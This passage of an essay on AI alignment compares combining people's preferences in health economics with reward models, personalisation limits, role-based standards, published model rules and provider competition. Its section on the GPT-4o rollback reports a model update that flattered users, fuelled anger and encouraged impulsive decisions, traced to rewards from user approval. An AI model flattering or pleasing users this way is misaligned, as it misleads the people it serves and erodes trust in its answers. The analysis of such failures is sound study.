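QALYs can also affect American prices indirectly. Ramagopalan and Pannelay point out that US policy increasingly ties drug prices to prices in other countries, where HTA bodies help determine what health systems pay. A foreign value set could therefore affect American patients even though US officials could not lawfully use it in the same way.

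The restrictions do not require individual valuations. Counting every added year of life equally also applies one valuation to everyone, and it ignores differences between patients even more completely than a value set does. Its justification is that it treats patients equally, not that it accurately represents anyone's preferences.

### Personal answers within common limits

AI developers can separate private and shared consequences much as a health service can. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and co-authors, 2023) proposes three levels of control over a language model. Governments set limits that nobody can remove. The organisation providing the system may add its own, such as a ban on sexual content in a school's chatbot. Users then adjust the system within those limits.

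Whether the limits hold depends on how a developer builds them into the system. Suppose a user's reward model gives a harmful answer a score of 12 and a safe answer 6. If the developer subtracts 5 points for harm, the harmful answer still scores higher, 7 to 6. If the developer instead removes harmful answers first and uses the reward model to rank the rest, no personal score can bring a removed answer back. The filter may still misclassify some answers, and a strict one will remove useful answers along with dangerous ones.

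Under this arrangement, users choose the length, tone and level of detail, and common rules cover harm to others. The hardest cases fall between the two. A user's wish for constant reassurance mostly affects that user, but it may be bad for them over time, and a company that profits from longer conversations has a reason to satisfy it.

### Standards tied to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as the target of training, whether they belong to one person or many. Preferences change over time and with circumstances, and people often construct them from deeper reasons and values. Averaging preferences across people cannot correct this, and it can hide disagreement about what is acceptable.

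Their alternative is to judge an AI system by standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. A student may prefer a tutor that writes the essay, but a good tutor helps the student learn to write it. An individual reward model that predicts this student's choices perfectly would reward the tutor for writing the essay. So would a pooled model if most students wanted the finished essay.

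The proposal also changes what developers should ask raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current methods confuse judgments about a particular standard with overall preferences. A rater who prefers the finished essay may still agree that a tutor shouldn't provide it. To record that judgment, developers would need to ask whether an answer is right for a tutor, not which answer the rater prefers.

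Even when an AI has a defined role, people's views still have to be combined, because parents, teachers and students may disagree about what a good tutor does. Negotiation can produce reasons and compromises that a survey would miss, but somebody still has to decide who takes part and what happens if the participants can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as a broad research agenda rather than a decisive case for any single claim.

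Standards for a role can also require individual valuations. Doctors are expected to respect an informed patient's choice of treatment, so a medical assistant that follows this standard should give symptom relief the weight the patient gives it. Under the same standard, the assistant would stop using the patient's valuation in some cases, such as when the patient asks for a drug intended for someone else.

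### Published behaviour rules

Some developers already publish common standards for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, ranks instructions by source, so users can change defaults such as the style of an answer but cannot override the company's basic rules. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines general principles with a short list of things Claude should never do, whoever asks.

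Staff at both companies wrote the rules rather than averaging raters' choices. The companies can use the rules to instruct raters, produce training examples and test models. One advantage over a pooled reward model is that critics can read a rule and argue with it, which they can't do with thousands of learned weights.

The rules still reflect the judgment of a private company. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some of the rules as a result. But the company chose the questions and decided which changes to accept. A health value set is usually based on a representative sample, while behaviour rules are based more on written reasons, so the two need different checks. For behaviour rules, the most important check is whether the model follows them.

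### The GPT-4o rollback

In its Model Spec, OpenAI had told models not to be sycophantic, that is, not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them. On 25 April 2025 the company nevertheless released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that did both. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

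In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 1.5. If approval counts half as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins 2 to 1.75. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins 2.5 to 2. The flattering answer wins whenever approval has more than two-thirds of the main signal's weight.

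OpenAI's tests before the release failed to stop it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on a reward based on users' approval, because flattery can raise both the trial results and the reward.

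The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can differ from what is good for users, and that a published rule needs its own test. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

In the ChatGPT sycophancy case, feedback from many users shaped one model for all of them, so the case provides little evidence about individual reward models. An individual model trained on the same kind of feedback might have reduced flattery for users who dislike it, or it might have learned which compliments worked on each person. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so generally. To compare the two kinds of reward model, researchers would have to train both on the same feedback, then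 measure whether users still endorsed the answers later.

### Competition between providers

If users could choose between many AI systems, no single company would have to find one valuation for everyone. In a simple model of such a market, 60 per cent of users want long answers, 40 per cent want short ones, and two providers each offer one style. If both providers offer long answers, each gets 30 per cent of the market. Either could get 40 per cent by switching to short answers, so competition leads the providers to serve both groups.

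The result depends on the size of the minority. If only 30 per cent of users wanted short answers, both providers would stay with long ones, because splitting the other 70 per cent would give each of them 35 per cent. A minority must make up more than a third of users to get its own product when there are two providers, and more than a quarter when there are three. This assumes that users know what they want, can switch freely and are all equally profitable.

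*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) models a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which has exactly the user's goals. It shows that the user can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own.

Suppose a patient in the smaller group values drug A at 40 and drug B at 66. One provider shares these values but earns a commission worth 30 points if the patient takes drug A, so it prefers drug A by 70 to 66. Another shares them but earns the same commission on drug B, so it prefers drug B by 96 to 40. The providers' values average 55 for drug A and 81 for drug B. The commissions cancel out, leaving the same 26-point gap in favour of drug B as the patient has. Whenever better advice would help the patient, it would also help at least one provider, so that provider has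 a reason to give it.

This fails if both providers earn a commission on drug A, since no weighted average of their goals can then remove the bias. The same problem would arise if every AI company earned more from longer conversations. Adding providers helps only if their biases differ. The model also assumes that providers pursue their goals strategically and that the user can make good use of what they disclose.

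In another version of the model, the user tries several systems and keeps the best one. This is closer to how people choose a chatbot, but it requires the trial to show which system serves them best. Users who tried the flattering GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it, so a short trial may favor the most flattering provider.

Even well-informed users would choose chatbots according to their own interests, so competition can widen the choice of style but gives providers little reason to protect people outside the conversation. A company whose chatbot refuses to help users break into other people's email accounts may lose those users to a competitor whose chatbot agrees, unless the same rule applies to both.
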